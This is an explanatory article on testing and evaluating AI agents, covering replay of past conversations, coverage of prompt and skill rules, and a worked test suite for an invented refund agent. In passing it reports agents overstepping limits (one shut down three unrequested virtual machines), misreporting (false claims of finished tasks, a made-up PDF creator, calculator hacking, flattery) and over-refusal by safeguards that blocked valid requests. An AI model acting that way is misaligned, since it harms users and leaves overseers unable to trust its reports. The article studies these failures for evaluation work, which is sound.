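OpenAI has continued to use the method. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it had the model rewrite the last reply in recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. The system card for GPT-5.6 Sol includes examples from a simulation of internal traffic. In one, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking and shut down the work running on them. OpenAI says the absolute rates of actions users had not asked for remain low. A smoke test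 would probably miss this failure, because its author would make sure the machines named in the request exist.

### What outsiders can predict from public chats

Outsiders don't have access to OpenAI's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether they could use WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models each rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real traffic.

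The old chats were surprisingly useful. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues report that estimates from these chats were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the chats are two years older than the model. But when the researchers used it to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could therefore tell common failures from rare ones, but would often be wrong about which of two similar models misbehaves less.

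Predictions were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour that matter most for agents, such as false claims to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that these errors were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, unless they averaged the two figures differently and a few very large errors dominate the first. In any case, WildChat contains little agent work. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample have at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

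Outsiders also can't normally read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0. The effect was largest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. A grader that sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the reasoning expressed doubt.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 of the chats to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Anthropic's Petri, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This may mean that everyday chats show how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or that both methods mostly measure general quality, and the researchers don't know which. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed when they used o3 instead, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. For other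 companies' models, nobody has compared the WildChat results with real traffic.

### What a replay leaves out

Past conversations don't include uses that only a new version makes possible. If a company lets its support agent issue refunds, none of last month's customers will have asked it for one expecting to get it. Ordinary traffic also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that for many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt during those weeks may explain some of the variation. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations.

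A replay also ends after one reply, so it doesn't show what the user would have done next. A single flattering answer may look harmless, but a user who hears every day that an idea is brilliant may leave a job over it. In early experiments, the researchers found that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. This is reassuring for the 20 categories they measured, but it is weak evidence about harm that builds up over weeks.

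The earlier part of each conversation also comes from the old model. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when their history contained mistakes. A new model may likewise pick up habits from the old one's answers. For GPT-5.4, using conversations from GPT-5.2 instead of its own made a fairly small difference. The difference may be larger when the two versions behave less alike.

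Detecting rare failures in ordinary traffic takes very large samples. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that a million conversations are unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in ten million, so it still uses adversarial testing and targeted searches for rare, severe failures.

Privacy rules limit who can use the method and on what data. OpenAI left out people who had not agreed to the use of their conversations, and those people may use ChatGPT differently from those who had agreed. A small company may have promised its customers that it will delete transcripts, or it may have too few transcripts for the method to work.

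### Comparing two prompts

Williams and colleagues changed the model and kept the conversations fixed. A developer can test a prompt change in a similar way, by changing only the instructions and keeping the model, tools and conversations fixed. For each sampled message, the model writes one reply under the old prompt and one under the new, and a grader marks both without knowing which prompt produced which reply.

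Generating replies for both the old and new prompts in the same simulation is safer than comparing simulated replies for the new prompt with recorded ones, because many of the simulation's faults then affect both sets equally. Simulating only the new prompt saves money, but a simulation can differ from the real product by a large factor, as the error in the calculator forecast shows. The developer would mistake that difference for an effect of the prompt.

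For example, a developer might replay 2,000 messages and find that both prompts get the same grade on 1,920. Of the other 80, the new prompt alone fails on 50 and the old prompt alone fails on 30. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time, so the new prompt is probably worse. The developer can then read the 50 new failures to see what they have in common, which an overall score would not show. Running the old prompt twice, as a control, shows how many grades change by chance.

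Where a replay starts matters when a prompt edit changes how conversations develop. Suppose a new prompt tells a refund agent to ask for the order number in its first reply. In the old conversations, the agent may have asked for it only after five messages, so a replay from message six tests the new prompt in a situation that it would normally prevent. Some replays should therefore start from the user's first message. To continue those conversations past the agent's first reply, the developer needs simulated or real customers. A gradual rollout can provide real customers, as long as the developer judges success by something better than whether they liked the reply.

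## How much of an agent's written instructions the tests exercise

An agent can pass every test even if the tests never exercise some of its instructions. If a refund agent's prompt has a rule about gift cards and no test customer pays with one, a perfect score is no evidence that the agent follows that rule. Coverage is the share of items on a list, such as the rules in a prompt, that the tests exercise at least once. Programmers have long measured code coverage by recording which lines run. The lines of a prompt don't run in this sense, so a tester must first decide what counts as one rule and what counts as exercising it.

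*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) examines how much of an agent skill's instructions the tests exercise. A skill is a reusable document of instructions for one kind of work, such as handling PDF files or building spreadsheets, which the harness makes available to the model. People share skills widely, and one PDF skill on the distribution site ClawHub had 114,000 downloads by the end of June 2026. Such a skill may explain how to extract text, how to read a file's metadata and much else. If a test only asks the agent to extract the text of an invoice, the agent can pass using just the instructions on text extraction, and the test doesn't show whether it would follow the rest.

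### From a written rule to a testable condition

Tan and colleagues rewrite each instruction as a condition and an expected behaviour, in the form "When this applies, the agent shall do that". One spreadsheet skill tells the agent always to use Excel formulas instead of working out values in Python and typing in the results. The condition is that the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, and the expected behaviour is that it uses Excel formulas to calculate them. The rule can then get one of three labels, as in these invented transcripts:

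| What the agent does | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a workbook and lists the customers who haven't paid | Not covered | It adds no calculated value, so the rule never applies |
| Writes =SUM(B2:B13) in the cell for the yearly total | Pass | The rule applies and the agent follows it |
| Adds up the twelve months in Python and types 48,200 in the cell | Fail | The rule applies and the agent breaks it |

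The last two workbooks look identical on screen, and a grader that only compares the total with the right answer passes both. But if someone corrects the figure for March, the typed total doesn't change. For coverage, a fail counts the same as a pass, because the test exercised the rule in both cases. The label must be based on evidence such as a tool call or the finished file, not on the agent's claim that it used formulas.

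A model drafts the list of rules from the skill document, and people then correct it. They remove background information, merge duplicates, split instructions that contain two rules and clarify vague conditions. They also drop anything without an observable effect, so the list covers only the testable part of the document.

For some rules, a test is of little use unless the user gives the agent a reason to break the rule. Suppose an airline allows free cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The rule applies to a customer who booked an hour ago, but the agent has no reason to break it. A better test is a customer who booked three days ago and insists it was this morning. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) therefore records four things for each test: the workflow, the rule, the user's action that could lead the agent to break the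 rule, and the criteria for success. It rejects any test that relies on details missing from the agent's database, such as a nonexistent reservation code, or whose criteria contradict the company's policy.

### How many rules a benchmark exercised

Tan and colleagues applied their method to SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests whether skills help agents complete tasks. Its 87 tasks came with 202 skills, and they extracted 4,283 rules from these, about 21 per skill. They chose five combinations of agent and model with high, medium and low success rates, and ran each combination three times on every task. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged from each transcript which rules the agent had exercised.

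| Model and agent | Rules exercised | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenHands | 45.51% | 40.23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands | 43.73% | 32.95% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 43.60% | 53.26% |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 41.64% | 37.55% |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 38.66% | 52.87% |

The agents that solved the most tasks did not exercise the most rules. But within each combination, successful runs exercised more rules on average (50–61%) than failed ones (42–48%). These ranges don't fit the table, where the overall figure for Claude Code is 38.66%, because an average can't be lower than all of its parts. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, but it could happen if one calculation pools all the rules and the other averages the percentages for each task, which gives more weight to tasks with few rules.

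The share of rules that at least one run exercised is probably higher than the reported 38.66–45.51%, because Tan and colleagues count each run separately. A rule that applied in one run out of three adds only a third as much as one that applied in all three. If two tasks use the same skill, its rules count once for each task. Not every task could reach 100%, since a skill may have one set of rules for new workbooks and another for existing ones. The list of rules that no run exercised will be more useful to a developer than the percentage.

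When a rule did apply, agents followed it 73.3% of the time in successful runs and 69.5% of the time in failed ones. So agents apparently broke more than a quarter of the applicable rules in runs that passed. Some of these rules may not affect the result, and others may matter to a user in ways the grader doesn't check, like the typed total. The judge may also have been wrong.

To check the judge, two people independently labelled 359 pairs of a rule and a transcript. They agreed with each other 98.05% of the time on whether the transcript exercised the rule, and 95.54% of the time on all three labels. The judge agreed with the human labels 88.58% of the time on the first measure and 81.89% on the second. Errors all in the same direction would shift measured coverage by about 11 percentage points, though errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. All 359 transcripts came from Codex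 with GPT-5.5, so the judge's accuracy on the other four combinations is unknown.

The judge is less reliable on whether an agent followed a rule. In 24 of the 359 cases, the judge and people both marked a rule as applicable but differed on whether the agent had followed it. If about half the sampled rules applied, that is roughly one verdict in six. This error rate matters for the next experiment, which starts from the rules that the judge marked as broken.

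### Emphasising the rules that agents broke

One failed task asked the agent to fill in a spreadsheet with information about a PDF, including its creator. The skill explained how to load the file before reading its metadata, but the agent skipped that step and made up a creator. Tan and colleagues wanted to know whether agents would solve more of these tasks if the skill stressed the instruction they had ignored.

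For each failed task in one run of each combination, a judge picked out the broken rules that had plausibly contributed to the failure. A model then rewrote the skill to make those rules more prominent, for instance by turning them into a checklist or a mandatory step. The rewrite was not supposed to add new information about the task. The agent then attempted the task three more times with the revised skill.

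| Model and agent | Recovery rate | Failed tasks solved per attempt, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 30.7% | 11.7 of 38 |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 18.1% | 8.3 of 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenHands | 15.8% | 9.0 of 57 |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 8.6% | 4.7 of 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands | 7.0% | 4.0 of 57 |

The recovery rates average 16.0%, but Tan and colleagues did not rerun the failed tasks with the original skill as a control, so they can't tell how many would have passed anyway. They name chance as the main threat to this result and say that the three attempts reduce it. The extra attempts give a steadier estimate of how often agents succeed with the revised skill, but they don't show how often agents would succeed with the original.

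Chance could account for all of the recoveries. Kimi K3's results on *E-Bench* imply that about 37% of the tasks it failed once would pass on a plain rerun. The model and tasks were different, so this can't replace the missing control, but it shows that a 16% recovery rate is not impressive by itself. Three more attempts at each failed task with the original skill would have settled the question.

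Agents also followed 43.8–66.2% of the emphasised rules when those rules applied again, after breaking all of them the first time. This comparison has the same problem, because an agent that follows a rule half the time will often follow it on the next attempt, and some of the original "fail" labels were probably mistakes. The researchers also reran only tasks that had failed, so they could not see whether a longer, more emphatic skill made agents fail tasks they used to pass. They describe their conclusion as "diagnostic, not causal".

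The labels still help the developer decide what to look at next. If no test exercised a rule, the developer can write a test that does. If the agent broke a rule, the developer can check whether the instruction is unclear, buried in the document or missing from the context when the agent needs it. In some failed tasks, the agent will have broken no rule because the skill doesn't cover the situation, and emphasizing the existing rules more can't fix those failures.

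### Tools, paths, states, boundaries and models

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes five coverage measures based on what the agent did and how its developer configured it. None of them requires anyone to extract rules from a document.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Share of the available tools that the agent called at least once | Whether it used them correctly; one trivial call is enough |
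| Paths | Distinct sequences of actions and tool calls, as a share of the estimated total | Whether a new sequence matters or only reorders harmless steps |
| States | Distinct situations the agent reached, after grouping similar ones | Any difference that the grouping removes |
| Boundaries | Share of the extreme values of tool inputs that a test tried, such as an empty list or a refund of zero | Unusual combinations of ordinary values |
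| Models | Share of the supported models that the team tested | Differences between tasks on the same model |

Tools, boundaries and models are easy to count because the developer knows the full list. Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take, so Bhardwaj estimates the total with a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area. If testers have seen d different paths, of which f₁ appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, the estimated total is d + f₁²/(2f₂). Many paths seen only once suggest that many others remain unseen.

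For example, if tests produce 12 different paths, six of them seen once and three seen twice, the estimated total is 18 and coverage is 67%. If the next run takes a new path, the count rises to 13 but the estimated total rises to about 21, so coverage falls to 61%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that a useful new test can lower the score. A team that blocks releases when path coverage drops would therefore penalise its testers for finding new paths.

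State coverage is 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct states the tests reached and λ is the number the tester expects. Reaching exactly the expected number gives a score of only 63%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that choosing λ is a "chicken-and-egg problem" because the tester needs test results to set it.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Partial gaps lower it less, and a suite that scores 100% on four measures but tests only a fifth of the boundary values still gets 72%. The separate scores are therefore more informative.

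A team can calculate these measures from recorded transcripts without running the agent again. It can apply them to real traffic as well as tests and see, for instance, that customers regularly use a tool that no test calls.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

The five coverage measures in *AgentAssay* may well be useful, but the paper has not shown that they are. Bhardwaj says his experiments confirm that higher coverage goes with finding more faults. For those experiments, 5,250 trials on five models, he reports tokens, cost and response times, but no coverage scores or fault counts. In a later experiment, every agent passed all its tests, so there were no drops in the pass rate to detect. Tests with deliberately introduced faults are still "in preparation".

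A fair comparison would also have to use suites of the same size. A suite with 500 tests will usually have higher coverage and find more faults than one with 50, even if coverage contributes nothing beyond the effect of having more tests.

Better evidence comes from a related problem, testing programs that a model writes from a prompt. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and Konstantinou, 2026) uses the model's attention, the internal weights that link parts of a text, to estimate how well a set of tests covers the prompt's requirements. Higher coverage was associated with finding more faults, and tests designed to raise it found over 30% more faults than tests guided by ordinary code coverage. This result may not carry over to agents, because the tests ran a finished program, whereas an agent interprets its instructions afresh on every run and may follow them differently each time.

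A more direct way to check a test suite is mutation testing, in which the tester deletes or changes one of the agent's instructions and sees whether any test fails. *AgentAssay* includes this method, and *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* uses it by altering one rule of an agent's policy and running the related tests. This can expose a test that exercises a rule without checking it. If the tester deletes the spreadsheet rule from the skill and every test still passes, either no test checks for formulas or the agent uses them without being told.

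Some parts of an agent, such as the harness code that makes decisions based on the model's output, need separate attention because no list of prompt rules contains them. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined how well existing tests cover this code. In the code that controls an agent's overall course, the tests exercised both outcomes of only 14% of the yes-or-no conditions, and neither outcome of 63%. In the code that handles tool calls, they exercised both outcomes of 38%. The faulty deletion of reasoning in Claude Code was a harness problem of this general kind, and a test suite that exercised every line of the system prompt could still have missed it.

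Systems in which several agents work together have more to test. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) counts which agents the tests reach, which permitted tools each agent uses, which forbidden tools the tests check, and which agents hand work to which others. Forbidden tools are easy to overlook because an ordinary task gives an agent no reason to try them.

Tests can also reach high coverage because there is little to cover. *FLARE* (2026), which generates varied inputs to find faults in AI agent systems, reports that ordinary runs often reach basic coverage because many current systems consist of simple agents with one job each. Its listed failures still include agents that departed from their instructions or left out a tool call.

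### Unwritten rules, unreliable agents and conflicts

A suite can exercise every written rule and still have no test for a fault that nobody foresaw. Hardly anyone would have thought to forbid calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 did it. But GPT-4o's flattery violated OpenAI's written Model Spec. A list of the Model Spec's rules and the tests for each could have shown before the release that the rule against flattery had no test.

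Coverage also counts a rule as exercised after a single run, whatever the result, so it is no substitute for repeated trials.

Even repeated runs of the same test don't show that a rule holds in other situations. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* gives the example of a policy that sensitive customer data requires verified authorisation. The policy has to hold for different users, tools and workflows, and for any order of requests. An agent might refuse in every run of a test where a stranger asks for a customer's address, but still include the address in a report that the stranger asks it to export.

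Two rules may also pass separate tests and then conflict, as the refund agent's rules on confirmation and deadlines could. The spreadsheet skill requires formulas for calculated values and forbids formula errors in a finished workbook. Suppose a user wants the average order value for each month, and August had no orders. Dividing August's sales by zero produces an error. The agent can satisfy both rules with a formula that leaves the cell blank when there are no orders, but it may instead type in a zero, which breaks the first rule. If every month in the test data has orders, both rules pass and the problem never comes up.

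An average skill has 21 rules, which form 210 pairs and many more combinations of three or more. The rules in most pairs are unrelated, so a person who knows the work can read the list and pick out the few that might conflict.

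## Building a fuller test suite for one agent prompt

An invented refund agent can show how a test suite grows from a single easy task. The agent works for an online shop, where it chats with customers, looks up orders, pays refunds and hands some cases to a person. Its system prompt contains eight rules:

1. Check the customer's name and postcode before discussing an order.
2. Refund an item only within 30 days of delivery.
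3. Pay refunds of up to $100, and hand larger ones to a person.
4. Pay only to the card or account that the customer used for the order.
5. Do not refund gift cards.
6. Do not refund the same item twice.
7. State the amount and get the customer's agreement before paying.
8. If the customer reports an injury, hand the case to a person.

The smoke test is one eligible refund. A customer gives the right name and postcode, asks for her money back on a $40 kettle that arrived ten days ago, and agrees to the amount. The agent pays $40 to her card.

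An agent that ignored most of the rules and paid everyone who asked could pass this test. The customer gives the right details, so the test doesn't show what the agent does when someone gives the wrong ones. It also doesn't check the limits on time and amount, the ban on gift cards and second refunds, or the rule about injuries. It uses only one wording of the request, with working tools and no conversation history.

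### One test for each rule

The next eight tests each change one thing about the kettle order, so that a failure points to one rule.

| Rule | Change to the order or request | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The customer gives the wrong postcode twice | No payment and no order details |
| 30 days | The kettle arrived 45 days ago | No payment, with the reason |
| $100 limit | The kettle cost $180 | A person gets the case; no payment |
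| Payment method | The customer wants the money on a different card | The agent offers only the original card |
| Gift cards | The item is a gift card | No payment, with the reason |
| Second refund | The shop refunded the kettle last week | No payment, with the reason |
| Agreement | The customer asks how much she would get, then leaves | The agent states the amount; no payment |
| Injury | The kettle burned the customer's hand | A person gets the case |

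Filling in the last column can expose an unclear rule before the agent has run. If the kettle burned someone, for example, rule 8 doesn't make clear whether the agent should refund the $40 before it hands over the case. Anthropic suggests that a task is ready when two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it, and notes that two engineers can read the same specification differently. The developer has to decide what the agent should do and put the answer in both the prompt and the test.

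Each task also needs a reference solution, a known correct set of actions that passes every grader. For the $180 kettle, this could be a short script that looks up the order, checks the postcode and opens a case for a person. If the script fails, the task or the grader is faulty, and the developer has found the problem without paying to run the agent.

### Boundary values

An agent that correctly refuses a refund after 45 days may still get day 31 wrong. Agents tend to make mistakes at the boundary of a rule, so five more tests cover boundary cases.

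| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| $99.99, day 10 | Pay |
| $100.00, day 10 | Pay |
| $100.01, day 10 | Hand to a person |
| $40, day 30 | Pay |
| $40, day 31 | Refuse |

If someone later edits the prompt for style and changes "up to $100" to "under $100", only the $100.00 test gives a different result. Writing the boundary tests also raises more questions for the developer, such as whether the $100 includes postage and whether delivery day counts as day 0 or day 1. The tests also need a fixed current date. Otherwise, a day-30 test with a fixed delivery date becomes a day-31 test the next day and fails an agent that behaves correctly.

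For a limit as important as this one, the shop should also program the payment tool to reject any payment over $100. The tests are still useful, because an agent that gets an error when it tries to refund $180 may split the refund into two payments of $90, which the tool would accept. A test for this has to add up the payments for the whole order.

### Cases where the agent should do nothing

Most of the tests so far end without a payment, so a developer who edits the prompt until they all pass may end up with an agent that refuses nearly everyone. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its Claude chatbot. It needed tests where the model should search, such as a question about the weather, and tests where it should answer from memory, such as one about who founded Apple. Finding the balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

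Each case where the refund agent should refuse can have a similar case where it should pay. A customer who says a manager approved her late refund should get nothing, but one whose order record contains a manager's approval might get the refund. In other cases the agent should take no action, such as when a customer only asks about the policy or changes her mind before agreeing.

A grader that checks only that no payment was made will also pass an agent that has crashed. τ-bench has a known flaw of this kind. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a program that did nothing passed 5 of the benchmark's 115 retail tasks. A refusal test should therefore also require that the agent looked up the order and gave the customer the right reason. A developer can check the whole suite with little effort by running two deliberately bad scripts, one that pays every request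 and one that does nothing. If either script passes a test that it shouldn't, the developer needs to fix the grader.

Forbidden actions can be common in one kind of work and rare in another. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, agents without extra safeguards changed the database when they shouldn't have in 19.3% of airline conversations but only 0.8% of retail ones. Adding safeguards that checked the evidence before each change did not significantly reduce these errors. In the cases the study traced, the safeguards blocked valid requests because the summary they read had lost the order's status and the customer's identity check. Such a safeguard would have looked excellent in a test suite made up only of forbidden requests.

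### Reworded requests

A reworded request should lead to the same refund. Checking this is an example of metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks that two related inputs give results that are related in the expected way, without working out the correct answer for every input. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes 191 such relations for language models and about 560,000 tests of 36 of them. Some relations require the result to stay the same, and others require it to change. For the refund agent, a hurried message with typos should lead to the same $40 payment, while moving the delivery date from 10 to 40 days ago should lead to a refusal.

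An agent is easier to test this way than a chatbot, because a test can check directly whether two refunds match in the database. Comparing two chatbot replies takes judgement, since they can differ in every sentence and both be fine. *ReliabilityBench* compares end states like this. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the benchmark reworded the requests and added irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. That is 14 more failures in 160 runs, but the test used only 20 tasks and a model that is now old, so it shows that rewording can matter but not how much it would matter here.

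Somebody should read the new versions before they go into the suite. "I'd like to return the kettle" and "kettle's no good, want my money back" look equivalent, but the second suggests a fault. A shop may treat faulty goods differently, so the agent may be right to handle the two requests differently. Five versions of a request that ends in payment and five of one that ends in refusal add ten tests.

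### Timeouts and bad data

*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) separates calls that never reach a tool properly from valid calls that the tool fails to complete. With payments, it is also possible that the tool completes the payment but its reply gets lost.

The agent gets the same timeout whether or not the refund went through. If it retries after a successful refund, the customer gets $80 for a $40 kettle, and if it gives up after a failed one, she gets nothing. The safe course is to look up the order again and check for the refund. Testing this takes two cases with the same error message, one where the database already shows the refund and one where it doesn't. Both should end with exactly one refund.

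The suite should include separate tests for bad data. A record may have no delivery date, or give the price as 4000 because another system stores it in cents. When the date is missing, the agent should hand the case to a person instead of guessing. Another test can deny the agent access to the order system and check whether it reports that it can't see the order.

The faults have to reach the agent, and in the Princeton reliability study, automatic retries probably hid most of them from it. The old and new prompts should also be tested with the same faults, or luck may look like a difference between the prompts. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) uses a fixed seed, a number that determines all the random choices, so every run has the same timeouts and refusals in the same places.

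### Old conversations and real failures

A test of a long conversation can start from a prepared history, as the running-total experiment did. Other tests can resume a conversation after a few hours or after the harness has shortened the history.

Resuming also creates new questions about the rules. Suppose a customer asks for a refund late on day 30, the agent states the amount, and she agrees the next morning. The prompt doesn't specify whether her request or her agreement has to come within 30 days. Here the shop decides to use the date of the request.

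The last tests to collect come from real use, because customers do things developers don't anticipate. Anthropic recommends going through the bug tracker and support queue, starting with the failures that affect users most. For an agent that isn't in use yet, the checks the developer already does by hand before each release are a good substitute.

### Nine tests instead of 81

Almost every test so far changes one thing at a time, so the suite can miss failures that need two conditions at once. If the price, the days since delivery, the state of the conversation and the behaviour of the order lookup each have three values, they form 3⁴, or 81, combinations, but nine tests are enough to include every pair of values.

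| Test | Price | Days since delivery at first message | Conversation | Order lookup | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 10 | New | Works | Pay |
| 2 | $40 | 30 | Resumed after two hours | Times out once | Pay |
| 3 | $40 | 31 | Resumed next day | Returns the order twice | Refuse |
| 4 | $100 | 10 | Resumed after two hours | Returns the order twice | Pay |
| 5 | $100 | 30 | Resumed next day | Works | Pay |
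| 6 | $100 | 31 | New | Times out once | Refuse |
| 7 | $100.01 | 10 | Resumed next day | Times out once | Hand to a person |
| 8 | $100.01 | 30 | New | Returns the order twice | Hand to a person |
| 9 | $100.01 | 31 | Resumed after two hours | Works | Unclear |

The four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, for a total of 54. Each test covers six combinations, one from each pair, so nine tests can cover all 54 only if no combination repeats, and none does in this table.

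Test 9 has already revealed a problem, because the refund is both too large for the agent to approve and too late under the shop's policy. Rule 2 suggests refusing it, while rule 3 can mean that a person should decide. The developer has to choose between these outcomes before the test can have a correct result.

The nine tests include every pair of values but only 36 of the 108 combinations of three. One missing combination is a customer who writes on day 30, when the lookup times out, and comes back the next day. In test 5, the agent finds the delivery date on day 30 and already has it when the customer comes back. In the missing case, it first sees the date the next morning, counts 31 days and wrongly refuses. This error occurs only when all three conditions occur together. Including every combination of three values would take 27 tests, and including every combination of four would take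 all 81.

Research on ordinary software suggests that testing factors in pairs is a good place to start. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the failures it studied, and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) found no failures that needed seven. However, testing pairs caught anywhere from 50% to 97% of faults in the studies that LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* summarises. One fault in a medical device occurred only when four conditions were met, including that exactly 31 days had passed.

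It is uncertain how well these findings apply to agents. Unlike a conventional program, which normally gives the same result for the same combination, an agent may pass test 5 today and fail it tomorrow, so each row needs several runs. The factors may also be harder to list, because a customer's choice of words can matter as much as the price.

A combination can be in the table without happening in the run. If the fourth column were a fault in the payment tool, the agent would never reach it in tests 3 and 6 to 9, where it shouldn't pay. A fault in the lookup is a better choice because every conversation needs the lookup. When factors have different numbers of values, or some combinations are impossible, a program can build the table. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several such programs, including ACTS and PICT.

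### Three ways to grade a refund

The database is the best place to check what the agent did. For the kettle, the grader looks for exactly one refund of $40, for the right order and to the right card, with no other changes. It should check this however the conversation ended. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that τ-bench graded an airline conversation only if the agent called a closing tool or the simulated customer gave a stop signal. One general-purpose agent often did its work without triggering either. When the researchers replayed and graded all its recorded actions, its accuracy on 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%.

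The database doesn't show whether the agent checked the postcode before or after it paid, so the grader also needs the transcript. Anthropic warns against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches the test's designers didn't expect. But when a rule prescribes the method, checking only the result is too lenient, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out. The refund grader can require the identity check to come before the payment and allow the other steps in any order.

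For tone and clarity, the developer needs a human or model judge. In Anthropic's invented refund task, a judge decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the result clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. The guide suggests judging each quality separately and letting the judge answer "Unknown" so that it doesn't have to invent a verdict.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong about what matters most. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* tested this on 2,160 customer-service conversations. When the judge graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's database check only 56.2% of the time. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The judge passed at least ten of the 11, even when given the policy. A stronger judge passed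 six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

A simple rule caught all 11 without a model. It checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one had happened. The comparison favours the rule, because the rule had part of the answer key and the judge did not. A developer who writes the tests also has that answer key, so the rule keeps its advantage in offline testing but loses it with live customers. The rule would still pass an agent that refunded $400 for the $40 kettle, because a change was due and one took place. The study is a single-author preprint, and 11 cases are few, but they are good reason not to let a judge decide whether a payment was correct.

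Before relying on a judge, even for tone, the developer should compare its verdicts with people's. Suppose people read 100 transcripts and find 80 acceptable and 20 unacceptable. If the judge passes 78 of the 80 and fails 8 of the 20, it agrees with the people on 86% of the transcripts. A judge that passed everything would agree on 80%, and this one still misses 60% of the unacceptable transcripts.

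The developer can use both error rates to correct the judge's totals. If the judge fails a share s of bad replies, a share a of good replies and a share f of all replies, the true share of bad replies is about (f − a)/(s − a). Here s is 0.4 and a is 0.025. If the judge fails 5% of new replies, the true share is about 0.025/0.375, or 6.7%. Because s comes from only 20 bad replies, its true value could be from about 0.19 to 0.64, which puts the true share of bad replies between 4% and 15%. Labelling more bad replies would narrow this range most.

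Some failures also do more harm than others. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) cites an observation that graders of web agents give the same zero to an agent that declines to act and one that leaks a customer's credit card details. The shop loses a few minutes if the refund agent hands an easy $40 case to a person, but it loses money and perhaps a customer if the agent pays a stranger. The developer should count forbidden payments separately so that a good average doesn't hide them.

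### How CORE-Bench's score rose from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the same model in a different harness and looked into the failures, and the score eventually reached 95%.

Anthropic uses this as an example of bad grading, but about two-thirds of the gain came from changing the harness. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the benchmark's own team, replacing the team's standard harness with Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%. Corrections to the tests added the other 17 points.

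The grading errors affected nine tasks, about a fifth of the benchmark. The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within the range those runs suggested. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as wrong. One grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer began 96.124991. Some tasks had more than one reasonable reading. The team removed another task because its dataset was no longer online.

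Nobody had noticed these errors when the best agents scored about 20%, because most runs failed for other reasons. Better agents got far enough for the grading to matter, sometimes by a correct method that the team hadn't foreseen. A test suite may therefore become unfair as agents improve. Anthropic describes a case at METR where some tasks told the agent to reach a certain score but the grader required it to exceed that score, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

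A looser harness isn't always better. Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher in the older harness than in Claude Code. The benchmark's team doesn't know why, but suggests that newer Claude models may suit Claude Code better or that detailed instructions hold stronger models back. The refund agent's test suite should therefore run in the same harness that customers use.

### Fresh databases and transcripts

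Every trial should start with a fresh copy of the database. Otherwise, the first run of the smoke test refunds the kettle, and in the second run a good agent refuses to refund it again, as rule 6 requires, and fails the test. The test setup also needs a fake payment service and a fake mailbox, so that no money or email leaves the shop.

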